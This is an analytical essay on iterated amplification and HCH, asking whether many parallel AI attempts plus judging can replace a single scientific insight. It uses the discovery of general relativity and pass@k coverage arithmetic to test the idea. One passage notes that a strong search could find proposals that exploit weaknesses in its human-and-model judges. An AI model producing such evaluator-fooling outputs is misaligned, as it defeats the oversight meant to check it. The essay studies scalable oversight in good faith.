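# Whether many parallel attempts by AI systems can add up to a large scientific leap, and what that means for iterated amplification

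## Iterated amplification and the objection from insight

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that their human overseers can neither do nor check unaided. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), developed it in the late 2010s. An overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, hands those to helpers and combines their answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly and becomes the helper for the next, harder round. Critics object that some discoveries cannot be made this way. General relativity is the usual example, since it is hard to see how anyone before Einstein could have split the search for it into small questions. Defenders usually reply that many attempts, plus a reliable way of judging them, can replace one person's insight.

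The proposal addresses a problem with the usual way of training AI systems, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rated highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike pointed out that people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks as AI progresses, so he expected training on human ratings to start failing. He hoped that AI could help people evaluate outputs. Iterated amplification is an early and unusually ambitious plan of this kind.

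### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification means answering a hard question by having a worker split it into parts and pass the parts to copies of that worker or of a trained model. Distillation means training one fast model to give directly the answers that the slow, amplified system gives. Iterated amplification repeats the two. The loop fits on one line, here in the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a forum critique of the scheme:

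Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

H is a human and A₀ is a simple starting agent. In the first round, H answers questions with help from many copies of A₀. This is slow, but it should work better than H or A₀ alone, and A₁ is trained on the resulting answers. In the second round, H works with copies of A₁, each of which can do roughly what H and the copies of A₀ did together, so H can take on larger questions. A human takes part in every round, but nobody has to assemble the whole crowd of helpers, because copies of the latest model do the work of all the layers below H.

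If distillation lost nothing and the rounds went on forever, the result would be an imaginary tree of copies of one person, each with limited time and able to ask further copies questions. Christiano calls this tree HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans consulting HCH".

A multiplication problem shows how such a tree works. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each worker fifteen minutes and uses the example "What is 351 × 5019?" (Ought was a research organisation that set out to test whether thinking can be divided up this way.) The worker at the top might ask one copy of herself for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. The first copy asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057, and appends two zeros to get 1,505,700. The second asks another copy for 50 × 5019, receives 250,950, and adds 5019 to get 255,969. The worker at the top adds the two results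 and answers 1,761,669. Of the five workers, only the one at the top saw the number 351, and the one who multiplied 5019 by 3 could not have known what the product was for.

Ought keeps the tree finite by giving the worker at the top a fixed budget of calls. She passes some of them down with each question and gets back any that the copy below does not use. HCH is the limiting case, with an unlimited budget. When the workers are real people, a worker who waits for a reply keeps thinking in the meantime and so gets more than her fifteen minutes. Ought's preferred remedy is to have a new worker take over after each reply, using only the written notes. Anything the earlier worker thought but did not write down is lost. This does no harm in arithmetic, but whether it does harm in physics is a large part of the dispute.

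Factored cognition is the hypothesis that difficult thinking in general can be split into many small tasks, as long multiplication can, with each task done by someone who sees little of the whole. Long multiplication is not evidence for the hypothesis, because schoolchildren already learn a procedure for splitting it, and the hypothesis is about questions for which nobody yet has such a procedure.

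A tree of workers can compute anything a computer can, but this doesn't show that factored cognition would work in the way amplification needs, with workers who understand the questions they are splitting. As Ought notes, once workers can pass one another pointers (labels that stand for data too large to read at a sitting), each of them could carry out a single step of a universal Turing machine. Workers used this way would be running a program that none of them understood, and their good sense would have no effect on what the program did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the scheme, made this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), where he compared such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

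### What the small steps were for

Alignment researchers liked the scheme because no step requires anyone to trust a mind they cannot inspect. Each worker in the tree does only what a sensible person can do in one sitting. In the training loop, H and copies of the previous model together oversee the new model. This combined overseer should be slightly more capable than the model it is training, so that it can check work that H alone could not. If the first model is trustworthy and each round preserves that, the last model is trustworthy too, even if it is far more capable than H.

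The argument depends on the clause "each round preserves that". In a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano described his aim as building weak agents that are not internally searching for harmful ends, combining them to make them more capable without introducing such a search, and then repeating the process. He never claimed that trustworthy parts always make a trustworthy whole. Yudkowsky expected the approach to fail, but he thought it rested on an idea that was a real advance on the alternatives, namely that a faithful enough imitation of a good person would share that person's good qualities.

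According to Yudkowsky, the workers' time is limited to about a day because the training needs a great many recorded examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough examples that each lasted a month.

Christiano also wanted aligned systems to be able to compete with unaligned ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cares about this more than the researchers at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation) do. A safe system that could never have an important new idea would not meet that standard, since people in a hurry would use something else.

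### Longer thinking, more attempts, more hands

Many copies of an AI system do not necessarily add up to a great deal of thinking, because the same amount of labour can go into a problem in quite different ways.

One person who thinks about a problem for a long time keeps her half-formed ideas, remembers what failed and why, and may eventually see something she had missed for months. Ought's nearest equivalent is a relay, in which each worker receives the question and the previous worker's partial answer, improves the answer and passes it on. A relay approximates long thinking only to the extent that the notes preserve the important parts of each worker's thinking.

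Alternatively, many people can each attempt the whole problem on their own. This raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but it doesn't make any of them cleverer. Someone must then identify the successful attempt.

Many people can also each work on a different part of the problem. Success then depends on whether someone can identify the parts before the work begins. HCH is designed for this, although its tree can also accommodate the other arrangements. A worker can put the same question to a thousand copies of herself, or pass a long chain of drafts down through her descendants.

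Christiano's early descriptions led readers to think that HCH gives the benefits of one person thinking for a very long time. He defined a person's considered judgment on a question as what she would answer after a few days' work with an oracle that returns her considered judgment on any other question she asks. He later offered HCH as his best specification of a person's enlightened judgment. In a later forum exchange, a sceptic asked where the idea that HCH gives the benefits of long thought had come from, and saw no reason to expect them.

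A defender answered with the example of buying a house. The buyer has to compare hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, on dozens of features such as safety, walkability and price. One buyer with enough time could work through them all. A buyer with many clones could send one to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and then use the verdicts to compare neighbourhoods in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one is left. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, this would take 120,000 small enquiries, 6,000 verdicts and thirteen rounds of comparison.

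The sceptic remarked that this assumes problems can be broken into parts. The defender agreed, and added that a larger alignment scheme needs this to be true of one question in particular, which is how good an AI's proposed action is. Another participant weakened the claim further, saying that HCH need not literally match a person who thinks for a long time. It is enough if a large team of non-expert copies can together do as well as an expert, and the comparison to long thinking was mostly an aid to intuition. The sceptic found this more sensible, because the original phrase suggests a structural similarity that does not exist.

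The sceptic seems to me to have had the better of it

Christiano told Yudkowsky that amplification cannot work better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a serious objection, because he expected even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers.

The total amount of labour is not what divides the two sides either. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, one doubter was willing to believe that 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could match one scientist with a year. The same doubter did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of work in total, could match one scientist with a week, unless they worked as mere components in a machine.

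### The objection from insight

The objection from insight concerns problems that, unlike the house buyer's search, do not start with a list of features to look for. Here, a discovery counts as a leap if its starting assumptions neither follow from accepted theory nor are required by the data of the time. To split the search for a leap into parts, the worker at the top would have to name the parts, but only someone who has already made the leap can identify them.

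A participant in another forum discussion of Christiano's work described how insight happens. Someone thinks about a problem for hours or years, and then a solution arrives seemingly out of nowhere. Presumably the mind has been building conceptual frameworks, testing them, and using them to guide a search. But people cannot observe themselves doing this, so they cannot write instructions for a copy that has only fifteen minutes to work. If hard science mostly depends on such moments, as Richard Ngo claims in the title of *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* (2022), then this limitation affects much of what people would want a powerful AI system to do.

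Yudkowsky's test case was more technical. He imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by evening, and then stops permanently. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He thought no everyday metaphor could convey the method well enough for engineering, and no agent runs long enough to understand it, let alone invent it.

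The objection applies even if amplification is safe, because an amplified system could be outcompeted. An AI system that learned by trial and error in increasingly complex environments might develop its own ways of finding new ideas, without anyone needing to know how they worked. An amplified system restricted to steps that H can spell out would then fall behind, and its safety would protect few people.

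### The search argument

Christiano's reply gives up on splitting the insight and instead divides a problem that calls for creativity into two tasks: generating solutions and evaluating them. William Saunders recorded the reply in *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018), which covers an online conversation with Christiano, Wei Dai and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Christiano was not worried about generating solutions, since a worker might take a random human example or look for an analogy to an example she already knows. Saunders asked whether safety would require a source of proposals that seldom produces harmful ones, or whether good enough evaluation would permit a brute-force search through any proposals. Christiano saw no good way to avoid solving the evaluation problem in either case.

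According to a reply in the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, a search through possible solutions, perhaps drawn from the proposals that people would make, can simulate a flash of insight. On this view, a task that can't be broken into smaller ones is no obstacle as long as certain other tasks can be, chiefly the task of judging the proposals.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

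1. An available proposer (a person or a model that produces attempts) comes up with the right idea with some usable probability.
2. Someone can afford enough attempts that differ from one another.
3. A competent judge can recognise the right idea among the wrong ones.
4. The judging itself splits into small tasks, and it withstands proposals that would fool it.

If all four hold, an amplified system can arrive at a leap even though no worker in it could have described the way there.

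The word "usable" matters most in the first premise. A program that prints random characters has a probability above zero of printing the field equations of general relativity, but that probability is too small to be useful. One scientist is unlikely to have the idea behind general relativity, and adding more scientists helps if each has some real chance of having it, but not if they share training that rules it out. Popular versions of the argument, in which twenty scientists have a better chance than one and a thousand a better chance still, omit this condition.

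Which odds are usable depends on the second premise, since odds of one in a million are good enough for a proposer that can try a billion times but far too low for one that can try only a thousand. Critics in the same discussions raised two worries about the number of attempts. The first was that somebody has to make sure the attempts cover the space of solutions, and some spaces have no obvious way to divide them up. The reply was that attempts can be picked at random, which removes the need for coordination but doesn't correct a proposer's bias toward certain kinds of solution. The second worry was that the search would be too large, since each extra binary choice doubles the number of candidates in a blind search, and a hundred such choices give about 10³⁰. Defenders replied that the search can be spread over several rounds, with distillation after each round guiding the search in the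 next, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from its own searches.

The third premise can be true while the fourth is false. A physicist with thirty years of training might recognise the right theory at a glance even if no arrangement of fifteen-minute workers could, and the argument would then fail. The search itself also threatens the fourth premise, because a search powerful enough to find a brilliant idea may also find a worthless or harmful one that happens to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Christiano's standard was that if the process that produced a design has information that counts against it, the evaluator should have that information too.

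The search argument therefore still depends on factored cognition. It uses many independent attempts to find the idea and many workers on different parts to judge it, so the hypothesis that thinking can be split has to hold for criticism instead of invention. This helps if criticism is easier to split than invention, but not if seeing why a strange new theory is right takes the same long immersion as thinking of it.

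### Splitting the insight itself

Other defenders of amplification deny that insights are indivisible. One of them, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that uploading a human brain to a computer involves a lot of separable work. There are several approaches, each with its own constraints. Assessing an approach requires building models, which requires comparing hypotheses and testing them against many observations. Different people can do these tasks, with some loss of efficiency. On this view, a flash of insight is the last of many modest steps, and it looks indivisible only because nobody recorded the earlier ones.

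The claim that insight can be split into small steps is separate from the search argument, and either could be true without the other. An idea that nobody can reach by steps might still turn up once in a million tries, and a tree of workers could then check it. It is also possible that the idea is far too rare to find with any practical number of blind tries, but can be reached through steps that a worker can manage. Christiano described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it by experiment on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. For leaps in physics, the historical record is the closest thing to such an experiment. If Einstein reached general relativity through a series of modest steps, that favours the claim that insight can be split, but it leaves open whether a group of strangers with fifteen minutes each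 would have known which of his steps to keep.

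## How general relativity was found, and whether it was one leap

Einstein worked on gravitation, with interruptions, from 1907 to November 1915. His papers, many of his letters and a notebook of private calculations survive, and historians have used them to follow the work almost page by page. Their account makes it possible to ask how much of the discovery one person had to make in a single leap, and how much was work that others might have shared.

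### What counts as a leap

Most discoveries start from assumptions that accepted theory or the data of the time already compelled, so they are not leaps. Some are increments, which keep a field's assumptions and apply them to more cases. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new materials, mostly by swapping one element for another within known crystal structures. Others are long deductions, which work out the consequences of accepted premises, however hard that is. For example, Maxwell's equations implied radio waves before anyone had detected them.

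Recombination is harder to classify. Darwin took the idea of competition for scarce resources from Malthus's economics and applied it to living things. Both parts already existed, but nothing in economics made it necessary to combine them, so a recombination can also be a leap.

The historian of science John Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, contrasts general relativity with two of Einstein's discoveries of 1905, for which the existing evidence gave more guidance. Special relativity, the theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, was implicit in the established laws of electricity and magnetism. The light quantum was implicit in recent measurements of heat radiation. Someone still had to work out both ideas, but for general relativity there was little to work from beyond the old observation that all bodies fall alike.

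In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew how he thought theories arise. Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) bases an argument about AI on this drawing. Sense experience is at the bottom, and a curved line leads up from it to a system of axioms, the unproved assumptions of a theory. The line represents a jump, which is the only step that has no rules. Logic then leads from the axioms down to particular statements, which people can compare with experience.

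Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, fits this picture to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, we know that rain wets the street and that it rained, so we conclude that the street is wet. In induction, we see wet streets on many rainy days and infer the rule that rain wets the street. In abduction, we see a wet street and suppose that it rained, because that would explain it. We may be wrong, since a burst pipe would also explain the wet street. This abduction is easy because everybody already has the idea of rain. The hard kind requires a rule that nobody has thought of yet.

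### From falling bodies to curved geometry

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity for his journal. Einstein checked whether each branch of physics was compatible with special relativity and found that gravity was not. In Newton's theory, if the sun moved, the earth would feel the change at the same instant, but in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. Spotting the conflict took only deduction. According to Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*, leading thinkers such as Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski saw no great difficulty in it, because gravity could travel at the speed of light and reach the earth about eight minutes later. If anything, there were too many ways to write such a law, all of them very close to Newton's in their predictions.

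Einstein again used deduction, and found that under these laws a body moving sideways would fall slightly less far than one dropped from rest. The difference was far too small to measure, and other physicists who knew of it ignored it. Einstein did not ignore it, because he wanted bodies to fall exactly alike. Norton says we can only guess why it bothered him so much. No experiment could have settled the matter for him, because none was precise enough to rule out so small a difference. Treating the rule that bodies fall alike as exact was a new assumption, though a modest one.

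Einstein then had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling from a roof does not feel her own weight. Conversely, suppose a physicist is in a closed box far from any star, and something pulls the box along with steady acceleration. When she lets go of objects, the floor comes up to meet them, so to her they all fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, just as they do under gravity. Ordinary mechanics already implies this. Einstein's principle of equivalence adds that the match holds for every physical process, including light and clocks, so the field in the box is a gravitational field. Nobody had evidence for that addition, and his 1907 article introduces it as an assumption. If the history of general relativity contains a single leap, this is the best candidate.

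The next four years were mainly deduction. Einstein showed that in an accelerating box a clock near the floor runs slower than one near the ceiling, and that light crossing the box bends downwards. He then guessed that the same happens in every gravitational field. In 1911 he realised that astronomers could test the bending during an eclipse. Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. This was lucky for Einstein, because his theory at the time predicted only half the bending that the finished theory predicts.

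By 1912 he had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. The speed of light, c, varied from place to place in it and took over the role of Newton's gravitational potential. Its first field equation was

Δc = kcσ

where σ is the density of matter, k is a constant, and Δ measures how far c at a point departs from its average nearby. When Einstein checked whether the theory conserved momentum, he found that it did not. A group of masses fixed to a rigid frame would have exerted a net force on itself. He repaired the equation by adding a term:

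Δc = k(cσ + |∇c|²/2kc)

Here ∇c is the rate at which c changes from place to place. The new term equals the energy density of the gravitational field, so gravity was now itself a source of gravity. The term corrected an error, but it conflicted with the accelerating box, where c increases linearly with height. In empty space the corrected equation makes the square root of c increase linearly instead, so the theory no longer allowed the field in the box. Einstein kept conservation of momentum and restricted his happiest thought to infinitely small regions.

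Another thought experiment led Einstein to geometry. In it, a disc ten feet across spins very fast, covered with foot-long rulers that turn with it. By special relativity, rulers shrink along their direction of motion. The rulers along the rim therefore shrink, while those along a diameter do not, so it takes ten rulers to cross the disc but more than the usual thirty-one to go round it. It follows that the disc's geometry is not Euclid's. Because Einstein had already tied acceleration to gravity, this deduction suggested to him that gravity goes with a change in geometry. The idea that gravity is a curvature of spacetime (space and time combined into one four-dimensional whole) was a further new assumption. Norton remarks that to us it hardly looks like a great leap, because all the pieces were available by the summer of 1912.

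Einstein did not know the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann went to the library and found a 1901 review article by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, who had worked out a way of writing equations that hold in any system of coordinates. This step was a very short search. The next step was to combine Einstein's physics with their calculus, which most physicists had never heard of.

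### The right equations, rejected in 1913

Einstein still had to find the field equations, which determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) describes how he searched from two directions. Sometimes he started with an expression that physics suggested, one that conserved energy and gave Newton's results for weak gravity, and tested whether it held in all coordinate systems. At other times he started with an expression that held in all coordinate systems and tested whether it made physical sense. The method worked early on for the law of energy conservation, and he wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page, but it failed repeatedly for the field equations.

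The attempt failed even though Grossmann had derived a quantity very close to the one in the finished theory. He started from the Riemann tensor, the standard mathematical measure of curvature. Any acceptable law had to reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak and steady, as it is around the sun. In the paper he and Einstein published in 1913, Grossmann mistakenly reported that a law based on this quantity would not.

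Historians disagree about the cause. Norton stresses that Einstein expected space around the sun to be exactly flat, while in the finished theory it is slightly curved. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, put more weight on how Einstein used certain extra conditions. Modern physicists treat these conditions as a free choice of coordinates that makes the theory easier to compare with Newton's. Einstein used them to remove terms from his equations, took what was left to be the law itself, and then found that it no longer did what he wanted. In December 1915 he told his friend Michele Besso that he and Grossmann had believed the equations broke the conservation laws and did not give Newton's law as a first approximation.

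On either account, Einstein had the correct proposal about three years before he published it, but rejected it because of a faulty check. The search argument depends on good judgment making up for a shortage of insight. In this case, Einstein had the insight but judged it poorly, and Grossmann's involvement did not prevent the mistake. Giving other people Einstein's steps and telling them to keep the good ones would not have been enough either, because Einstein himself did not know which steps were good.

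Einstein now built field equations solely from the physical requirements that they conserve energy and momentum and agree with Newton's theory. Historians call the resulting theory the "Entwurf", after the German word for "sketch" in the paper's title. Its ten equations were complicated and had no clear geometrical meaning. They also did not hold in all coordinate systems, even though that had been the point of the new mathematics. He had deduced them from requirements that were partly wrong. He then tried hard to prove that the defect was a virtue. His "hole argument" was supposed to show that no acceptable theory could hold in all coordinates, and in 1914 he thought he had proved that the "Entwurf" equations were the only possible ones, but both proofs were flawed.

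Other people noticed some of the problems with Einstein's theory before he did. Besso warned him in about 1913 that it could not treat the forces of rotation as gravity, and Einstein ignored him. Levi-Civita disputed parts of the 1914 paper in early 1915, and Einstein conceded nothing. In September 1915 Einstein found the rotation problem himself. He wrote to Freundlich that his mind was in too deep a rut to find the mistake and that he would probably need somebody "with unspoiled brain matter". Parallel workers would have been useful here, provided they did not share his assumptions and he listened to them.

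In October his proof of uniqueness collapsed too. On 4 November he gave the Prussian Academy new equations based on the Riemann tensor, the same ones he had considered and dropped three years earlier. On 11 November he sent a correction, on 18 November a calculation of Mercury's orbit that agreed with observation, and on 25 November the final field equations:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side of the equation describes the curvature of spacetime, and T_ik on the right describes matter and energy. The metric g_ik determines distances and times, R_ik and R are two summaries of curvature, and κ is a constant.

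Norton's older account of that November is that Einstein gave up on physical reasoning and let the mathematics guide him. Janssen and Renn think Einstein changed one thing in the formalism he had built for the "Entwurf" theory in 1914, the quantity that represented the gravitational field, and that the rest followed from this change. Einstein called his old choice "a fateful prejudice". If Janssen and Renn are right, the two seemingly wasted years on the flawed theory produced most of the machinery for the correct one, and someone starting afresh in October 1915 would have been at a disadvantage. *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf* expresses the same view in its subtitle, *General Relativity: A Triumph of Einstein and Grossmann's Erroneous "Entwurf" Theory*.

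### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Zahavy accepts that the years after 1913 were largely a laborious search, of a kind he thinks AI systems could take over. His argument is about 1907, when Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so induction could not have led to the new theory. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms either, because it has to start from axioms. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks Einstein managed by imagining what a falling or accelerating body feels. He calls large language models (LLMs) "structurally incapable" of this jump because they have no bodily experience to draw on, and he suggests training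 AI systems in simulated physical worlds.

The claim about data is right for prediction errors. Djajadikerta describes a similar case from medicine. William Farr mapped London's cholera deaths and found that they fell with height above the Thames, which he attributed to bad air collecting in low places. Better statistical analysis of his records would have improved forecasts but could not have produced the idea of a germ in the water, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

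But Einstein had other signals besides prediction errors. Newton's theory contradicted special relativity, and Zahavy himself thinks a model could notice such a contradiction. There was also an unexplained coincidence: the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are separate quantities in Newton's theory, yet experiments had found them equal to about one part in a billion. This caused no prediction errors, because Newton's theory works if the same number is used for both. A system that looked for coincidences as well as errors could have started from this one, but it would also have found plenty that mean nothing. Nor could it have worked out the right repair from the contradiction alone, since Poincaré and Minkowski could think of several.

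Within a finished theory, axioms by definition cannot be deduced, but historically one person's axiom is often the conclusion of earlier reasoning. Zahavy lists seven assumptions that Einstein had gathered by 1913, and two of them look like jumps: the equivalence principle, and the demand that the laws of physics treat accelerated observers on the same footing as others. Of the other five, agreement with Newton for weak gravity was a requirement on any theory. Einstein copied the general form of the field equation from Newtonian gravity and took the mathematical description of matter and energy from the physicist Max von Laue. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein deduced that gravity must be a source of gravity. Free fall along the straightest available path generalises the old law of inertia, though applying it to gravity requires the equivalence principle.

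A careful judge would not have approved either assumption as a secure truth. Einstein restricted the equivalence principle in 1912, and his theory of 1913 contradicted it altogether. Norton reports a growing consensus that the finished theory does not extend relativity to accelerated observers in any interesting sense. Erich Kretschmann had already objected in 1917 that almost any theory can be written to hold in all coordinates. The assumptions helped Einstein find the theory even though they do not support it now. A system that discarded every proposal with a doubtful premise would have discarded these.

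Zahavy's weakest claim is that the jump needs a body. His evidence is what Einstein later said about his own thinking, which is poor evidence. Janssen and Renn found that Einstein soon forgot the physical half of the route he had taken in 1915 and remembered only the mathematical half. Einstein himself told an Oxford audience in 1933 to watch what theoretical physicists do and not to listen to what they say about it. The 1907 article compares two reference systems, one accelerating and one at rest in a gravitational field, and following the comparison requires no bodily sensation. Even if Einstein reached the idea by imagining a fall, there could be other ways to reach it. Zahavy offers no experiment in which a model failed to make the jump.

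The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a report on the paper, adds that Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases, but not the kind that requires inventing an explanation. The distinction is reasonable but a matter of degree. The claim that acceleration and gravity are the same thing uses only words that already existed, and the hard part was taking it seriously.

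### Whether the assumptions were enough

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. If so, machines could do a long and exhausting part of the discovery, and the search argument would need to cover only the assumptions.

Whether this is right depends on what goes on the list. Norton argues that Einstein's famous principles could never have led to the theory by themselves. Much of the work fell to dull requirements, above all that energy and momentum be conserved, and when a grand principle clashed with that requirement Einstein gave up the principle. Zahavy's seven assumptions do not include conservation. Taken literally, his version of the field equation is

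R_ik = −κT_ik

which lacks the term ½g_ik R. If energy and momentum are conserved, this equation forces the density of ordinary matter to be the same everywhere, which is plainly false. With conservation on the list, the rest is nearly automatic. The curvature side must be a combination of R_ik and g_ik R if it is to hold in all coordinates and stay simple in its second derivatives, and conservation then fixes the −½. (It still allows a constant multiple of g_ik, which Einstein added in 1917 when he applied the theory to the universe as a whole.) Any competent system would presumably think of conserving energy, so the concession survives in this amended form.

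Zahavy also suggests that a machine could catch errors like that of 1913 by dropping assumptions and seeing what follows. Seven assumptions have only 128 subsets, so trying them all would take little computation. But the search could only drop assumptions that had been stated, and the one that misled Einstein, that space near the sun is flat, was on nobody's list of principles because he took it for granted. Somebody would first have to go through the calculation and write down everything it relied on. That job looks as though it might be split among many small workers.

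Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a team on science and reasoning at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about the assumptions themselves. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that general relativity rests on few empirical facts: the finite speed of light, the symmetry that protects it, and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. He said these leave a limited number of options, which many language models could explore in parallel, with one told to treat the equality as important and another told to give up simultaneity. He also called the theory an extreme case and said that physicists got very lucky with it. His options are easy to list now because we know which ones mattered. In 1907 the list would also have included a hidden planet, a repair like Poincaré's, and many ideas now forgotten because they led nowhere.

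### Rivals, and a different route

If several people were about to find general relativity, it can hardly have depended on a leap that only one person could make. Einstein did have rivals. In January 1912 Max Abraham published a theory that fitted Newton's gravity into Minkowski's spacetime in the simplest way. Einstein was, by his own account, "bluffed" by its beauty for two weeks. He then decided it was untenable because it let the speed of light vary, which broke the spacetime structure it was built on. Abraham had taken the idea of a varying speed of light from Einstein, so his attempt was not independent.

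Gunnar Nordström's theory was a more serious competitor. It described gravity by a single number at each point and stayed much closer to special relativity. When Einstein presented the "Entwurf" theory to a congress in September 1913, he preferred Nordström's theory to the other rivals. According to *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2017), his one criticism was that it conflicted with Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia comes from all the other matter in the universe. Einstein later abandoned that principle. Nordström's work shows that a capable physicist could work on the same problem without Einstein's main assumptions and arrive at a respectable theory. Because that theory was wrong, his work also shows that interest in a problem does not guarantee the leap to the right answer.

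David Hilbert came closest to finding general relativity before Einstein. Einstein lectured at Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and by the autumn Hilbert, perhaps the greatest mathematician of the time, was recasting the theory in his own way. In the physicist Kip Thorne's account, Hilbert found the right law within weeks by an elegant mathematical route while Einstein made one mistake after another. Norton agrees that Einstein only narrowly kept his priority. Someone else could therefore have taken the last step. But Hilbert started from Einstein's framework, which already linked gravity to curved spacetime. His work shows that someone else could repeat the deduction, but not how long it would have taken anyone else to come up with Einstein's idea of 1907.

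In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions had rivals who gave up or published late. He thought a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would together have made the same discoveries eventually. The search argument relies on a claim close to this one. However, a pattern across science as a whole is weak evidence about its rarest cases. People who make the same discovery at the same time have also usually read the same books, so their attempts are not independent in the way that separate throws of a die are.

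Physicists later found a way to derive Einstein's equations by starting from a particle that carries gravity, rather than from a falling observer or curved spacetime. In quantum theory a particle carries each force, and the particle's spin, a fixed property of its type, determines much of how the force behaves. Like charges repel because the photon has spin 1. Masses attract, which points to a particle of spin 2, and because gravity reaches across any distance, the particle should have no mass. The derivation therefore treats gravity as a massless spin-2 field in the flat spacetime of special relativity, with energy and momentum as its source. The field has energy of its own, so it must also act on itself. Including that energy changes the equations, which changes the energy, which requires another correction. Richard Feynman taught a version of this argument in the early 1960s, and in 1970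 Stanley Deser showed how to sum the corrections in a few steps to get general relativity.

Einstein made the first of these corrections in 1912, when he had to count the gravitational field's own energy as a source of gravity to conserve momentum. The spin-2 route shows that physicists can reach general relativity without starting from his 1907 insight about free fall, and a search is more likely to succeed if several starting points lead to the same theory. But nobody could have taken this route in 1907, because it relies on quantum ideas that physicists developed decades later. Those who did take it also knew which equations they hoped to reach, and physicists still argue about how much that knowledge shaped the derivation.

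## How many independent attempts a rare idea takes

The history of general relativity cannot show how likely any one physicist was to have Einstein's idea of 1907, because that history happened only once. But we can calculate how many attempts a given likelihood would require. The calculation uses p, the chance that a single attempt produces the right idea, and k, the number of attempts.

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure leaves the odds of the next attempt unchanged, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

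coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers also write coverage as pass@k. When p is small, (1 − p)ᵏ is very close to e^(−pk). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts. With 1/p attempts, coverage is only about 63%.

| Attempts | Coverage if p is one in a thousand | Coverage if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
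| 3,000,000 | over 99.99% | 95% |

A thousand scientists have a better chance of success than twenty in both columns, but in the right-hand column the improvement hardly justifies hiring a thousand. Coverage also includes successes even if nobody notices them.

### When the idea is out of reach

If a single attempt has no chance of success (p = 0), coverage is zero for every k. But no experiment can establish that p is zero, because n failures in a row show only that p is probably below 3/n. *Rethinking LLM Pruning* (2026) describes a test with 2,048 responses to each of several hundred mathematics problems, and says that unobserved successes "may be rare rather than impossible". Even if all 2,048 responses to a problem fail, about one attempt in 700 could still succeed.

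A more awkward case arises when nobody knows whether the proposer has what the idea requires. Suppose that with probability q it lacks the idea altogether, perhaps because its training left out a necessary concept, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability p. Then

coverage = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

and no number of attempts takes it past 1 − q. With q at 90% and p at one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give coverage of 9.5% and a million give 10%. Failures are informative here. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the proposer has the idea or lacks it should, after 3,000 failures, be about 95% sure that it lacks it, and would do better to find another proposer than to keep going.

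A thousand copies of one model count as a thousand attempts for p but only one proposer for q, because they all have the same gaps. If ten different proposers each had a 90% chance of lacking the idea, and their gaps were unrelated, the chance that all ten lacked it would be 35%, and the ceiling on coverage would rise from 10% to 65%. In practice, different proposers' gaps are usually related.

### The same sum in bits

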